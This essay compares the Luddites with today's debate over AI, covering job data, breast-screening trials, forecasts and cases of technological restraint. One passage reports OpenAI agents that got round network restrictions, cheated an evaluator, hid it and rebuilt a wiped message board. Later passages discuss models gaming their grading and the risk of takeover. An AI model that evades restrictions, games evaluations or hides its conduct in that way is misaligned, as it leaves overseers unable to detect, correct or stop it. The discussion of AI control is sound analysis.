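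Luccioni and LaCroix are right about the incentive, but a warning can suit a company and still be true. Some warnings also come from people who have given up their jobs in the industry. *Who Can Say No?* (Rosenbacke, Rosenbacke and colleagues, 2026) mentions Jacob Coxon, a researcher who resigned from Anthropic in September 2026 and said that the laboratories were "gambling with our lives". Many opponents of AI also have more specific targets than their slogans suggest, such as data centres, whose power use can be measured. Luccioni and LaCroix themselves list places, from San Francisco to Thailand, that have temporarily halted the construction of data centres.

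Frontier development, the development of the most capable AI systems, is also specific enough to judge. Rosenbacke and colleagues want each company to say who could stop the training or release of such a system, shut down an agent that is already running, or end the use of a system in a decision that affects people's lives. A company can answer this without defining intelligence.

Unclear boundaries cause trouble for legislators. South Korea's definition of AI refers to the imitation of human thinking, while the European Union's emphasises autonomy. An American executive order required reports only on models trained with more than 10²⁶ arithmetic operations, and Luccioni and LaCroix think the order was out of date almost as soon as it took effect. But the largest laboratories are clearly developing frontier AI, wherever a law sets the lower limit.

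### A use, a model and the development effort

People who ask whether AI harms the common good may be asking about a use of it, a model, or the effort to build more capable systems, and each needs a separate judgment.

One use of AI is reading hospital scans. This use is the closest match to a frame in a workshop, because the hospital can compare its results with those from before and stop using AI if they are worse.

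An AI model is a trained system that may have thousands of uses. Judging it means considering all of them, including those its developer never intended. Withdrawing a model to stop thieves from using it would also take it away from radiologists. A developer can try to block particular uses instead, so the verdict on a model depends partly on how well the blocks work.

Little in 1812 resembled the research, investment and computing that now go into developing more capable AI systems. Inventors improved the power loom for decades, but no firm had announced that it meant to build a machine that could do nearly every job. Most of the good or harm that AI development might do lies in the future. The fair comparison is with slower development, or with development aimed at narrower systems, such as tools for medical research.

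Someone can welcome the scan reader, want tighter limits on the model and think companies are building its successors too fast. A supporter who talks about cancers found early is defending a use, and a critic who talks about extinction is attacking the development effort, so they may both be right. But the verdicts affect one another, because money from useful products helps pay for the next model, and the hospital would have no scan reader if nobody had built the earlier models.

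### Judging machines before anyone has built them

Most Luddites judged machines that they had worked on or beside. The Lancashire weavers had less evidence, because power looms were still rare and did most of their damage later. They predicted that damage fairly well, but they were judging a machine that was already weaving cloth. Much of the argument over advanced AI concerns systems that do not exist yet, such as a superintelligence that might cure ageing or escape from its makers.

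In 1980 David Collingridge, who studied how societies make decisions about technology, described what people now call Collingridge's dilemma. While a technology is new, people could easily change it but know too little about its harms to justify doing so. By the time they can see the harms, he wrote, "control has become costly and slow" (quoted by Genus and Stirling in *Collingridge and the dilemma of control*). The power loom fits this pattern. Parliament could easily have stopped William Horrocks's loom in 1803, but it had no evidence that the loom would ruin anyone. By the 1830s the evidence was plain, but whole towns depended on power-loom mills.

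The effects of AI are hard to predict partly because its developers do not control what others do with it. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (2026) lists among its unsolved problems how to foresee harms that appear only after others have built a system into their products. Developers can also miss harm inside their own companies. According to Rosenbacke and colleagues, in May 2026 OpenAI's engineers noticed some unauthorised network traffic from the company's agents but did not understand what it meant until an audit in July.

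A technology becomes harder to control over time because people and institutions adapt to it. *Social Control of Technological Risks* adds that groups form with an interest in keeping it. With AI, some of this is happening before the most capable systems exist. Rosenbacke and colleagues cite an estimate that Anthropic alone made agreements for up to $517 billion of computing in the eleven months to August 2026, many with multi-year commitments. AI development could therefore become very hard to stop while people are still unsure what it will produce.

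*If Innovation in AI Systematically Violates Fundamental Rights* (2025) points out that Collingridge did not think his dilemma was hopeless. Genus and Stirling complain that writers cite the dilemma but neglect his remedies. Collingridge favoured "corrigible" decisions, meaning those where mistakes would be discovered quickly and cost little to correct. He also advised keeping several technologies available. Genus and Stirling explain that a society can change course more easily with many small units than with a few huge ones that have expensive, specialised equipment.

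By this standard, the hospital can use its scan reader fairly safely if it keeps enough radiologists who can work without it. Concentrating AI in a few companies with enormous data centres is nearly the opposite of what Collingridge recommended.

### Whether anyone can uninvent AI

Some fierce critics of AI think it is too late to refuse it. In *AI sucks. Hating it is not enough*, Cecile (2026) accuses AI companies of enabling mass surveillance and threatening billions of workers, but also writes that "we cannot uninvent it, we cannot boycott it out of existence" and wants people to fight over how it develops.

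Her claim is most convincing for models whose developers have published the weights, the numbers that a model learns in training. Anyone with the weights and suitable computers can run the model. A hosier who lost a frame to the Luddites had to pay for another, whereas deleting one copy of the weights leaves all the others working. Taking the files off a website doesn't help much either, because it cannot recover the versions other people have already made from them (*The Moral Check*, 2026).

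A company that keeps a model on its own computers could still withdraw it from every customer in a day, while the croppers around Huddersfield took weeks to clear the shearing frames from the small workshops.

Most opponents of AI could achieve their goals without erasing the knowledge of how to build it. Italy closed its nuclear plants even though its engineers still knew how reactors work. People can also decline to build systems that nobody has invented yet, which is mostly what people who propose slowing AI development want.

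Discover Magazine's *Is AI Dominance Inevitable?* describes a common argument that resisting AI is as hopeless as the weavers' resistance to the loom. The UMass Boston ethicist who wrote the article considers this argument misleading. Luddite history supports that view less than it might seem to, since the weavers did lose. But soldiers and the threat of hanging helped defeat them, so the outcome depended at least partly on a political choice.

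### When rivals keep building

Grace (2022) wrote in *Let's think about slowing down AI* that opposing an AI likely to destroy the world is about as Luddite as refusing radioactive toothpaste. She complained that people who feared extinction from AI had dismissed the idea of slowing it without much thought. She used "slowing" to mean cutting funds, moving researchers to safer work, or halting some kinds of system until there was good evidence they were safe.

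The usual objection to slowing down is that a rival would take the lead. Rosenbacke and colleagues report that the heads of the largest laboratories said in September 2026 that progress was too fast and that none of them could slow down alone. Dario Amodei of Anthropic added that democracies feel they have to stay ahead of China.

Grace answers with a simple game between two players. A player who builds a powerful weapon, or a powerful AI, loses 1 unit. If only one player builds, that player takes 10 units from the other. But once anyone builds, there may be a chance of a disaster in which both players lose 10. The table shows one player's average result.

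| Chance of disaster if anyone builds | Both wait | You build, rival waits | You wait, rival builds | Both build |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | +9 | −10 | −1 |
| 50% | 0 | −1 | −10 | −6 |
| Certain | 0 | −11 | −10 | −11 |

Regardless of what the rival does, each player should build if there is no chance of disaster and wait if disaster is certain. If the chance of disaster is 50 per cent, each player should copy the other, so two players who trust each other can both wait.

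With these numbers, building is always best if the risk is below 45 per cent. Grace gives 5 to 10 per cent as the typical estimate among machine learning researchers, which is far lower, so racing seems to be the better choice in her game. But she made up the game's numbers, and she says that extinction would be much worse than ten times the cost of building. If each player loses 100 units in a disaster, the threshold drops to about 8 per cent.

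In Grace's game, a player whose rival is certain to build should also build unless the risk is above 90 per cent, because the game assumes that a second builder adds no danger. The game therefore supports an agreement to stop more strongly than it supports stopping alone.

Rivals sometimes reach agreements. Rosenbacke and colleagues cite the two Cold War superpowers, which opened their missile sites to each other's inspectors in 1987. Grace thinks countries can also converge without a treaty. Hardly any have pursued human genetic modification, although it might make them more competitive, and a scientist who edited babies' genes in China went to prison.

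She also guessed that convincing the ten most important lab leaders of the danger would slow AI considerably. The events of September 2026 partly tested this, and persuading the leaders was evidently not enough by itself. Amodei wrote that the industry must slow down, and Elon Musk, Sam Altman of OpenAI and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind broadly agreed. Amodei and Altman then committed their companies to giving outside evaluators permanent access, which may make AI safer but doesn't slow it.

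### Technologies that people turned down

Grace's essay appeared on the website of AI Impacts, a research group whose *Resisted Technological Temptations Project* collects cases in which someone could have gained a great deal from a technology but held back because it might harm others. The researchers went looking for such cases, so their collection can show that restraint happens but not how often.

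Italy refused nuclear power for almost forty years and could still reverse that decision. It voted against nuclear power in 1987, after the Chernobyl disaster, and had closed its four plants by 1990. In 2011, after the Fukushima accident, 94 per cent of voters rejected a plan to build new ones. AI Impacts' *Resisted Technological Temptation* (2023) quotes a pro-nuclear Italian government's claim that giving up nuclear power had cost more than €50 billion. In September 2026, the Senate voted 81 to 51 for a law that allows nuclear power to return but does not yet authorise any reactors (Zampano, *40 years after Chernobyl, Italy greenlights a return to nuclear energy*, 2026).

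Refusing nuclear power also did harm. AI Impacts cites an estimate that closing half of Germany's nuclear plants added $3.4 billion a year in running costs and climate damage, and led to 1,100 extra deaths a year from air pollution. The reduction in nuclear waste and accident risk was worth about $0.2 billion a year. If those figures are roughly right, the people who protested out of concern for the common good did it more harm than good.

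Another case is geoengineering, specifically cooling the Earth by releasing reflective particles high in the atmosphere. AI Impacts estimates that this would cost $1–10 billion a year and bring benefits worth $1–10 trillion a year by mid-century. Scientists published only one or two papers a year on geoengineering before 2006 because the subject was taboo. Then the editor of a climate journal broke the taboo, and by 2009 they were publishing more than fifty a year. But opponents prevented both of the outdoor experiments that scientists attempted between 2010 and 2023. Governments were unwilling to try geoengineering without experiments, while some opponents of experiments argued that nobody had shown the method to be safe.

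The benefits may be less certain than those figures suggest. Gruener (2026) writes in *A Plan to Answer the Sunlight Reflection Question* that after six decades of research, nobody knows whether the world could ever use the method responsibly. The restraint is also weakening. The start-up Stardust has raised $75 million to develop reflective particles and wants governments as customers (Young, 2026, *Stardust has raised $75m to develop sunlight-reflecting particles*).

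The third case that AI Impacts investigated is vaccine trials in which doctors deliberately infect volunteers. Such trials might have brought covid vaccines into use more than a month sooner and saved many thousands of lives. AI Impacts' *What stops valuable technologies from being pursued?* attributes the caution about these trials partly to the fact that people blame regulators for approving something harmful but give them little credit for approving something good.

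AI Impacts doubts that all of this applies to AI. Many benefits of nuclear power, such as cleaner air, earn the power company nothing, whereas AI companies can probably sell much of the value they create. The taboo on geoengineering worked while the field was tiny, but many people have already built careers in AI. A single AI system might also endanger the whole world, whereas the danger from nuclear plants grows roughly in proportion to their number.

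Italy could refuse nuclear power while France adopted it, and even import nuclear electricity from its neighbours. A country or a hospital can similarly refuse a use of AI. But if developing advanced AI carries a risk of extinction, a country that refuses to take part still faces that risk. The cases therefore give more hope to people who want to keep AI out of schools than to those who want to prevent superintelligence.

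Grace thinks even a year or two of delay could be worthwhile, because safety research would continue and politics might change. She also expects any halt to end eventually. Italy's vote supports that expectation, though forty years would be far too long for a sick person hoping AI would find a cure.

### Losing most trades, and losing control

The shearing frame threatened croppers but not carpenters or clerks. Displaced workers could look for another trade, although the women who lost their spinning work found that it might be far away or closed to them. If advanced AI can do most kinds of work, there may be few trades left to move to. In the invented town of 100 households, most of the town would then lose out instead of ten families, and it would be hard to accuse them of presenting a sectional interest as the common good.

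A society with such machines would probably be rich enough to compensate everyone who lost work. Whether it would do so depends on who has power. British workers eventually claimed a share of the gains partly through trade unions, and a strike works only if employers need the strikers. Breaking frames similarly put pressure on hosiers by stopping work they depended on. People whose labour nobody needs would have to rely on their votes or on the goodwill of whoever owned the machines.

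Some researchers fear that people would lose their say in decisions as well as their pay. *Why do we need social singularity?* (Jedlička, 2026) summarises a hypothesis called gradual disempowerment, in which AI replaces people first as workers and then as decision makers. AI-generated material transforms the culture, and governments no longer need much help from citizens to run efficiently. Institutions slowly stop serving people, even though no machine has seized power.

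Jedlička finds this unlikely because hardly anyone in the story fights back. He compares an invention to an open door that people can choose not to walk through, an image he borrows from Alex Roland, who has written on war and technology. The Luddites support his point that people resist. But they lost even though employers still needed most workers at the time, so resistance alone may not prevent the outcome.

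An AI system might resist its owner's attempts to stop it, a serious concern that croppers never had about shearing frames. Rosenbacke and colleagues describe how the agents in the OpenAI incident got round network restrictions, cheated an evaluator and tried to hide it. OpenAI wiped the message board the agents used to communicate, but they built another within days of the tests restarting. The company did stop them, but a scientific panel set up by the United Nations concluded that this did not guarantee that people could control more capable systems. Luccioni and LaCroix are still right that OpenAI was responsible, because it ran the agents and missed the signs for about two months, even though no human directed their individual steps.

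Rosenbacke and colleagues argue that people give control away gradually, each time they delegate. In their view, a person is in control only if they can detect a serious problem, challenge the decision, stop the system and reverse what it has done. In 1812 a mill owner could stop his frames at any time, but the croppers couldn't make him. With advanced AI, even the owner might eventually be unable to stop it. The demand to "put down" harmful machinery assumes that someone can still do so. For a system that might escape control, people would have to decide whether to run it before they started it, when they would know least about what it would do.

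## What is known so far of AI's benefits and harms

Researchers have had four years to measure the effects of AI use since OpenAI released the chatbot ChatGPT in November 2022. They know most about its effects on jobs, because employers keep monthly payrolls, and about a few medical uses, because hospitals can run trials. They know much less about its effects on crime and companionship. The greatest hopes and fears concern systems that companies have not yet built, and researchers can only forecast what those systems will do.

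### Young workers in exposed jobs

The most detailed job figures come from ADP, which runs payrolls for American firms that together employ more than 26 million workers. *Canaries in the Coal Mine* (Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen, 2026) uses ADP's records of 3.5 to 5 million full-time workers a month from January 2021 to June 2026. It ranks occupations by exposure, meaning how far a language model could take over or speed up their tasks, and divides them into five groups. Software development and customer service are among the exposed occupations.

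Employment in the whole sample grew by about 6 per cent between November 2022 and June 2026, and by about 4 per cent in the group most exposed to AI, so there is no sign of mass job losses. But the number of workers aged 22 to 25 fell by about 11 per cent in the two most exposed groups, while it rose by about 10 per cent in the other three. Employment of young workers in the exposed jobs was therefore about 19 per cent lower than if it had grown as fast as in the other three groups. This shortfall was 15 per cent in July 2025.

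This gap arose mostly because employers hired fewer beginners, not because they dismissed more of them. Experienced workers show no comparable gap. Brynjolfsson and colleagues suspect that AI is better at knowledge people can write down, which graduates bring from college, than at what people learn through practice. Using data on how people use Anthropic's model Claude, they also found that young workers lost ground in occupations where people mostly hand tasks over to it, but not in those where people mostly use it to help with their own work. If AI is reducing the hiring of beginners, the affected occupations could eventually run short of experienced workers too.

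The table shows how much employment growth for workers aged 22 to 25 in the occupations most exposed to AI lagged behind growth in the least exposed. Brynjolfsson and colleagues tested other explanations for this gap by adjusting for how exposed occupations differ from the rest, but they do not claim that AI caused it.

| Adjustment | Gap in percentage points | Standard error |
|---|---|---|
| None | 17.9 | 3.6 |
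| Sensitivity to interest rates | 17.8 | 4.1 |
| Working from home | 15.2 | 4.6 |
| Share of workers with a degree | 9.1 | 5.3 |
| All three | 8.0 | 5.7 |

Interest rates explain almost none of the gap, but education explains about half of it. What remains after all three adjustments could be due to chance, by the rough rule that an estimate less than twice its standard error could be. Graduates may have had a bad few years for reasons unrelated to AI. But if AI does the work that new graduates used to do, adjusting for education removes part of AI's effect from the estimate.

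Others blame working from home for the loss of junior jobs. According to HCAMag's *Is it really AI hollowing out Canadian junior jobs*, Peter John Lambert and Yannick Schindler found that the jobs people can do from home are largely the jobs exposed to AI, so a study that considers only one factor may attribute the effects of both to it. When they separated the two, the effect of AI on junior hiring largely disappeared. But when Brynjolfsson and colleagues accounted for remote work using Lambert and Schindler's measure, the gap they had found shrank only from 17.9 points to 15.2. The results may differ partly because Lambert and Schindler studied the junior share of new hires, while Brynjolfsson and colleagues counted young people in work.

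Timing also makes it harder to attribute the fall in employment to AI. Iscenko and Millet (2026) point out that vacancies in the most exposed American occupations peaked in March and April 2022, more than six months before ChatGPT appeared, and then dropped sharply. They regard the later fall in employment as the delayed result of that hiring freeze. A freeze in 2022 could well have started the decline, but it does not explain well why the gap was still widening in 2026.

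It is also unclear how well ADP's clients represent the country. In *No Widespread Displacement, but the AI Employment Gap for Young Workers*, Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen (2026) acknowledge that the gap is larger in their sample than in national surveys.

### France and Canada

French employers have cut back on young recruits too. *Generative AI*, an October 2026 study by Bergeaud, Bertheau and colleagues for the Banque de France, compared hiring across more than 1,500 occupations. According to Journal du Net's *Les embauches en CDI des jeunes actifs reculent dans les métiers exposés* (2026), permanent hires of people aged 21 to 29 had fallen since November 2022 by 28.3 per cent in the occupations most exposed to AI and by 7.5 per cent in the least exposed. The difference was smaller for older workers. But fewer permanent contracts were ending, too, and firms that reported using AI intensively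 did not differ significantly from others in total employment.

Delacroix (2026) reported this study under the headline *L'IA vole 75 000 emplois par an aux jeunes diplômés* ("AI steals 75,000 jobs a year from young graduates"). The 75,000 are permanent contracts that employers did not sign with people in their twenties, graduates or not, and some of those people may have found temporary work instead. The French comparison also has the same weakness as the American one, because occupations exposed to AI differ from others in many other ways.

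In Canada, AI seems to have had less to do with young people's job troubles. According to Statistics Canada's *Canadian employment trends in the era of generative artificial intelligence* (2026), employment generally grew between November 2022 and December 2025 regardless of an occupation's exposure to AI. Academica's *StatCan analysis examines impact of generative AI on workforce* adds that growth was weaker for people under 30, but also for people without a degree, which would be unexpected if AI were mainly displacing graduates.

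Statistics Canada found little evidence that AI caused the decline in youth hiring (MoneySense, *Little evidence AI is to blame for decline in youth hiring*). Hiring of young people also fell in jobs with little exposure to AI (Head Topics, 2026, *StatCan study finds little evidence AI is driving youth hiring decline*).

The Canadian research centre CSLS (2026) attributes more than 89 per cent of the recent rise in youth unemployment to weak hiring and very little to layoffs. It also finds that the teenage employment rate is the lowest in fifty years, excluding the pandemic. Few teenagers do the office work most exposed to AI, so something other than AI must be holding back much of the hiring. AI could still be making matters worse in exposed jobs, as the French figures suggest.

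### Whether the job losses are general or lasting

So far, AI has not caused a general loss of jobs. Total employment has grown in the American sample and in Canada. Among Americans aged 22 to 25, growth in less exposed jobs offset most of the decline in exposed ones, so employment fell by only 1.9 per cent. In this respect, young Americans are more like the Victorians who stayed out of bootmaking because they had other choices than like the hand spinners. But payroll data do not show whether someone who hoped to be a programmer took a worse job or gave up looking.

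Nobody can yet tell whether the losses will last. According to the French Treasury (DG Trésor) paper *Artificial Intelligence and Its Effects on Employment* (2026), studies cannot determine AI's total effect on employment because too little time has passed and firms still make only modest use of it. Early evidence can be misleading. In 1806, three years after William Horrocks patented his power loom, hand-loom weavers were still prospering. Early losses can also fade, as they did in Lancashire after the riots against spinning machines.

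### Who gets the extra output

If AI lets people produce more, the community could gain even while some workers lose. Software is a good place to look for such gains because programmers took up AI early and leave records of their work. Demirer, Musolff and Yang found that AI raised coding activity by up to 180 per cent but software releases by only 30 per cent, according to MIT Sloan's *AI boosts worker productivity — but does that translate to final outputs?* (2026). Downloads did not rise to match. At the top of that range, each release took more than twice as much coding as before.

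Releases are a rough measure, because a much better program still counts as one release, and software a bank writes for its own use isn't counted. But people still have to decide what to build, test it and persuade somebody to use it, and faster coding doesn't speed up those steps. Firms that reorganise those steps might eventually produce far more software or need far fewer programmers, and the early figures are compatible with either outcome.

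INSEE (2026), France's statistics office, found signs that employment in computer programming had fallen over the previous two years, while the industry's value added was rising in both France and the United States. This raises the question of who receives the gains when fewer people produce more value.

Genre and Parpais (2026) surveyed some 7,000 French firms early in the year. Two-thirds of firms with at least 20 employees used generative AI, and 31 per cent of those using it had already seen productivity gains. Over the next three years, firms expected larger gains and moderately fewer jobs, but no significant fall in their prices. If they are right about prices, customers will save very little, unlike the ninety households in the invented town, and most of the gain will go to owners or to the workers who keep their jobs. Competition could still force prices down later.

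### What refusing AI would have cost

A randomised trial can directly measure what is lost by going without a technology, because the comparison group does not use it. In a trial reported by Gommers and colleagues (2026) in *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening*, about 106,000 Swedish women had breast screening either with AI or in the usual way, in which two radiologists read each scan. The AI system marked suspicious areas and scored every scan for risk, which let one radiologist read most of them alone. Radiologists working with AI found 80.5 per cent of cancers at screening, against 73.8 per cent for the usual pairs, and raised no more false alarms. Screening without AI therefore missed about seven more of every 100 cancers. Interim results had also shown that AI cut the work of reading scans by 44 per cent, according to a 2026 report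 by ecancer.

Finding a cancer does not always save a life, because some tumours grow too slowly ever to cause harm. Cancers found between screenings, which are often fast-growing, were 12 per cent less common in the AI group, but that difference could be due to chance. The trial is still much stronger evidence than the studies of jobs, because it randomly assigned women to screening with or without AI.

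Women benefit from AI mammogram reading only if their health service offers screening, so most of the benefit goes to people in richer countries. Taxpayers also benefit where the public pays for radiologists' time. But the Swedish system only reads mammograms, and its trial began before ChatGPT existed, so a halt to developing more capable general systems would not have deprived anyone of it.

The mathematical results of autumn 2026 came from general systems. OpenAI (2026) reported in *Working with academic communities to build scientific understanding* that in October its models proved the local smoothing conjecture, a 1991 problem about how sharply waves can focus. The proof also settles the Kakeya conjecture in every dimension. That conjecture concerns how little space a needle needs to turn round, and mathematicians had proved the three-dimensional case only in 2025. In November an AI-assisted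 proof settled the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about how prime numbers are distributed.

That month OpenAI also released a new method for linear programming, the mathematics behind many factory plans and airline timetables. The number of steps it takes does not depend on how many digits the figures have. Sophie Huiberts (2026), a researcher in the field, called finding such a method one of two big open problems in optimisation in *The poly Hirsch conjecture is solved!*

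If companies had stopped before building these models, mathematicians might have waited decades for some of the proofs. It is less clear how much the wait would have hurt anyone else. A theorem proved a year later is still true, and existing linear programming methods already run fast in practice, whereas a woman whose cancer goes unnoticed for a year may have lost her best chance of treatment. Anyone may read the proofs, but for now they mainly benefit mathematicians and OpenAI's reputation. The results matter more as evidence that general AI can do original research. If it could do such research on medicines, people would die because of a delay, but the proofs alone do not establish that it can.

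### Hackers and companions

On 24 November 2026, the UK government's National Cyber Security Centre reported "a marked rise" since September in attacks by people using AI agents. The attackers combined automated tools with cheap open models or with illicitly resold access to other models, according to *UK cyber agency, threat companies tracking rise in AI-assisted hacks* (CyberScoop, 2026). They used familiar methods, but AI made the attacks faster, cheaper and more persistent. The agency thought good security practice would have prevented nearly all the attacks it had seen.

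The agency sees many attacks, so its judgement is well informed, but it cannot observe what would have happened that autumn without AI. Better detection may explain part of the rise. The low cost of attacks is the most worrying feature, because it makes small targets worth attacking, and a village school or a small clinic is less likely than a bank to have good security. The victims may never have used AI. Defenders can use the same models to find and repair weaknesses, so they could gain the advantage. If a company withdrew its own model, that would not stop the attackers who use open ones.

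Evidence about AI companions is harder to interpret. *Massive New Study Shows How Young People Feel About AI Companions* (404 Media, 2026) describes a Gallup survey of more than 16,000 people aged 15 to 22 in 16 countries. A third had used AI as a companion, and 68 per cent had asked it for advice. Those who used AI as a friend reported more loneliness.

We would expect the link between loneliness and chatbot use if Leo XIV were right that simulated affection can weaken the desire for human company. But we might see it too if AI friends were helping, because lonely people have more reason to look for a companion, just as people in pain have more reason to take painkillers. Moving to a new town could also make someone both lonely and more likely to talk to a chatbot.

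Researchers could distinguish between these explanations by following the same young people for several years and checking whether loneliness came before or after the AI friend. A better test would be to give AI companions to a randomly chosen group of volunteers and compare them with the rest. About 93 per cent of those surveyed had at least one strong in-person friendship, so AI has not replaced human friends for most of them, though it is impossible to tell from one survey whether those friendships are getting weaker.

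### How forecasters reach their numbers

AI systems that don't exist yet can't be tested, so forecasters usually take a measure of ability that has risen steadily, decide what level would matter, and extend the trend to that level. Suppose, using invented figures, that AI can finish jobs that take a person eight hours, and that this length doubles every four months. A job that takes a working year, about 2,000 hours, is eight doublings away, or 32 months. If each doubling takes seven months instead, the wait is 56 months. If AI speeds up its own development, so that the first doubling takes four months and each later one takes 10% less time than the last, the wait is 23 months. Forecasters who agree about what AI can do now can therefore disagree by years about when it will reach a given level.

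*Q3.5 Timelines Update* (AI Futures Project, 2026) estimates that AI is already accelerating research at one laboratory, and bases its forecasts mainly on evidence of this speed-up. All its authors now expect that AI able to replace the best human AI researchers will probably arrive in 2027, unless people deliberately slow development substantially. They give a 35 to 65 per cent chance that AI will beat top experts at virtually all tasks before 2028. Previously, the author who expected researcher-level AI soonest gave it only a 50 per cent chance of arriving before 2029.

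One laboratory's estimate is a narrow basis for such a large claim, and the software figures show that much more activity can produce only a little more output. But sounding extreme is not a good reason to dismiss the forecast, since AI helped to prove the Riemann hypothesis in the same month, which few people would have predicted two years earlier. If the forecast is right, studies of jobs up to June 2026 will soon be a poor guide to the labour market.

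A forecast that AI will take control from people also needs an argument about how such systems would behave. *'Sock puppets'* (Forbes Australia, 2026) reports that Paul Christiano, a pioneer of training AI on human feedback, said at the Hinton Lectures in Toronto in November 2026 that he saw "a high risk of an AI takeover within the next three years". The worry is that training rewards models for scoring well, which is not the same as helping people, and that models are learning to game the grading. The OpenAI agents that cheated an evaluator this year did something similar on a small scale. There is no trend line from cheating on a test to seizing power, so the warning depends on Christiano's judgement of how far such behaviour will go as models improve and whether people can correct it in time.

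Other forecasters have given far lower figures for the worst outcome. *Forecasting Existential Risks* (Karger et al., 2023) describes a 2022 tournament in which specialists and "superforecasters", people with a record of accurate predictions, tried to persuade one another. The median superforecaster gave a 0.38 per cent chance that AI would cause human extinction by 2100, and the median AI specialist gave 3 per cent. Extinction is a narrower outcome than takeover, so these figures do not directly contradict Christiano's. The superforecasters also underestimated AI's progress in mathematics, giving it about a 2 per cent chance of reaching gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025. It did so in July 2025.

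Some economists are also sceptical about the benefits. Daron Acemoglu, who published work on the weavers with Simon Johnson in 2024, estimated in *The Simple Macroeconomics of AI* (2024) that AI would raise productivity by about 0.7 per cent over ten years. He judged that AI could affect about 20 per cent of the economy's tasks, that firms would find it profitable to use AI for 23 per cent of those within the decade, and that they would save about 14.4 per cent of the cost of each. He multiplied these figures (0.20 × 0.23 × 0.144) to get 0.0066, or about 0.7 per cent.

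This method lets anyone see which number to dispute. If AI could affect 40 per cent of tasks, and firms used it for half of those and saved 30 per cent on each, the gain would be 6 per cent. Acemoglu took his numbers from studies of earlier models. Current models often finish software tasks that would take a skilled person a day or more, so his estimate now looks too low. It also leaves out most of what AI might add by making discoveries.

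### Measured and forecast effects

The table summarizes these findings. Cancers found and jobs lost can't be added together because they have no common unit. The verdicts on particular uses of AI depend mostly on measurements and could change with another few years of data. The last three rows cover the effort to build more capable AI, where the verdict depends almost entirely on forecasts.

| Use or activity | Effect | Measured or forecast | Verdict so far | What would reverse it |
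|---|---|---|---|---|
| Office work and programming | Young Americans' employment in exposed jobs 19% short of keeping pace | Measured, cause disputed | Probable harm to beginners | The same gap at firms that do not use AI |
| Writing software | Coding up by as much as 180%, releases up 30% | Measured | Small gain for the public | Many more people using the new software, which would make the gain large |
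| Breast screening | 80.5% of cancers found, against 73.8% | Measured in a randomised trial | Benefit | Proof that the extra cancers were mostly harmless |
| Mathematics | Proofs of long-standing conjectures | Measured, practical value unknown | Benefit, mainly to mathematicians | A collapse in the number of people able to understand and use the proofs |
| Hacking | "Marked rise" in attacks with AI | Observed, without a comparison | Harm | Defenders using AI to repair flaws faster than attackers find them |
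| Companionship | Young people who use AI as a friend report more loneliness | Measured, correlation only | None yet | A trial showing harm or relief would provide a first verdict |
| Developing more capable AI | AI replaces the best AI researchers in 2027 | Forecast | Depends on who controls it and who shares the gains | Not applicable until there is a verdict |
| Developing more capable AI | Takeover within three years | Forecast | Overwhelming harm if the risk is high | A reliable way to check what a model will do when nobody is grading it |
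| Developing more capable AI | Productivity up about 0.7% in ten years | Forecast, from older models | Small benefit | Cheap automation of many more tasks, which would raise both the gains and the displacement |

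## How supporters of AI use the Luddites

The cases for and against advanced AI rest largely on forecasts, so both sides look to history for support. Supporters of AI usually present the Luddites as people who feared a machine and turned out to be wrong. Michigan Public's *Get with the times* (2026) reports that on a podcast in 2026, David Friedberg, a technology investor who advises the White House, criticized the belief that AI will destroy jobs as "a Luddite idea".

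### How the name became an insult

On 16 December 1811 The Times reported that a workman named John Ingham would stand trial for sending a lace manufacturer a threatening letter signed "Ned Lud and Co." This is the earliest reference to Ludd cited in *Luddite* (2025), a history of the word on the website Wordorigins. The Times used "Luddites" on 30 January 1812 in a report of frame breaking at Ruddington, near Nottingham. The Hull Packet used "Luddism" that September.

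For more than a century after the machine breaking, the word "Luddite" was rare and referred only to the machine breakers. The earliest broader use in the Wordorigins history is from February 1947, when a Houston Chronicle columnist wrote that he was not suggesting "a Luddite attitude toward atomic energy", then asked for more regard for the social consequences of new devices. So even then, a writer urging caution about a technology felt he should first deny being a Luddite.

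Google's count of words in digitised books shows use of "Luddite" rising about 300-fold between 1960 and 2000. The count contains errors, so the trend is more reliable than the figure. Computers gave people more new technology to argue about, and the word's broader meaning let them use it in more situations. But that meaning leaves out the distinction the frame-breakers at Bulwell made between wide frames and standard ones.

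### The argument from past machines

Marc Andreessen co-founded Andreessen Horowitz, a venture capital firm that has invested billions of dollars in AI. In *The Techno-Optimist Manifesto* (2023), he wrote that markets and invention had raised living standards for hundreds of years "despite continuous howling from Communists and Luddites". He reasons inductively that because people feared earlier machines and life got better anyway, people who fear AI are probably wrong too.

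In May 2026, his colleague David George gave more detailed historical examples in *The “AI Job Apocalypse” Is a Complete Fantasy* (George, 2026), under the heading "Luddite Fails". About a third of American workers farmed in the early twentieth century, but about 2 per cent did by 2017. Farm output almost tripled, and the workers moved into factories, shops, offices and hospitals. Electricity ran the machines in 5 per cent of American factories around 1900 but supplied almost 80 per cent of manufacturing power by 1930, and it created new industries. After spreadsheets arrived, the United States lost about a million bookkeepers and gained about 1.5 million financial analysts.

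These examples are good evidence against what economists call the Luddite fallacy, the belief that labour-saving machines cause lasting unemployment across the whole economy. George traces that belief to the false premise that there is a fixed amount of work to do, known as the "lump of labour". If that were true, every task a machine took over would leave less work for people.

Fortune (2023) summarised Andreessen's argument, made in June 2023, that the premise is false. Machines let fewer people make the same goods, so prices fall, customers have money left over, and their spending creates jobs elsewhere. Suppose that 100 translators each translate one document a day for £100. AI then lets each of them translate two, and the price falls to £50. If customers now order 150 documents, they spend £7,500, which pays 75 translators. If they spend the remaining £2,500 of their original £10,000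 on restaurant meals, it can pay 25 cooks and waiters the same wage. Total employment hasn't changed, although translation has lost a quarter of its jobs.

The 25 people whom the restaurants hire may not be the 25 who lost their jobs. George's own examples also don't follow the people who lost their jobs. American travel agencies employ about half as many people as in 2000, and he says the others found work elsewhere because the share of the population with a job is about the same after adjusting for ageing. But that share doesn't show what the former travel agents do or earn. Average pay at travel agencies rose from 87 per cent of the private-sector average to 99 per cent, which he counts as a gain for those who stayed, but part of the rise could have come from the worst-paid agents leaving. He also denies that spreadsheets doomed the bookkeepers, though he reports that their number fell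 by about a million.

George accepts that AI will bring "painful transitions" and supports retraining, so he disagrees less with someone who worries about translators than his tone suggests. The Luddites mostly did not commit the fallacy named after them. The stockingers complained about their piece rates and untrained workers, not employment across Britain, and growth in other trades did not address those complaints. Andreessen claims that "300 years of history" prove that technology drives wages up, but those years include the three decades around the Luddite rising when average real wages did not grow.

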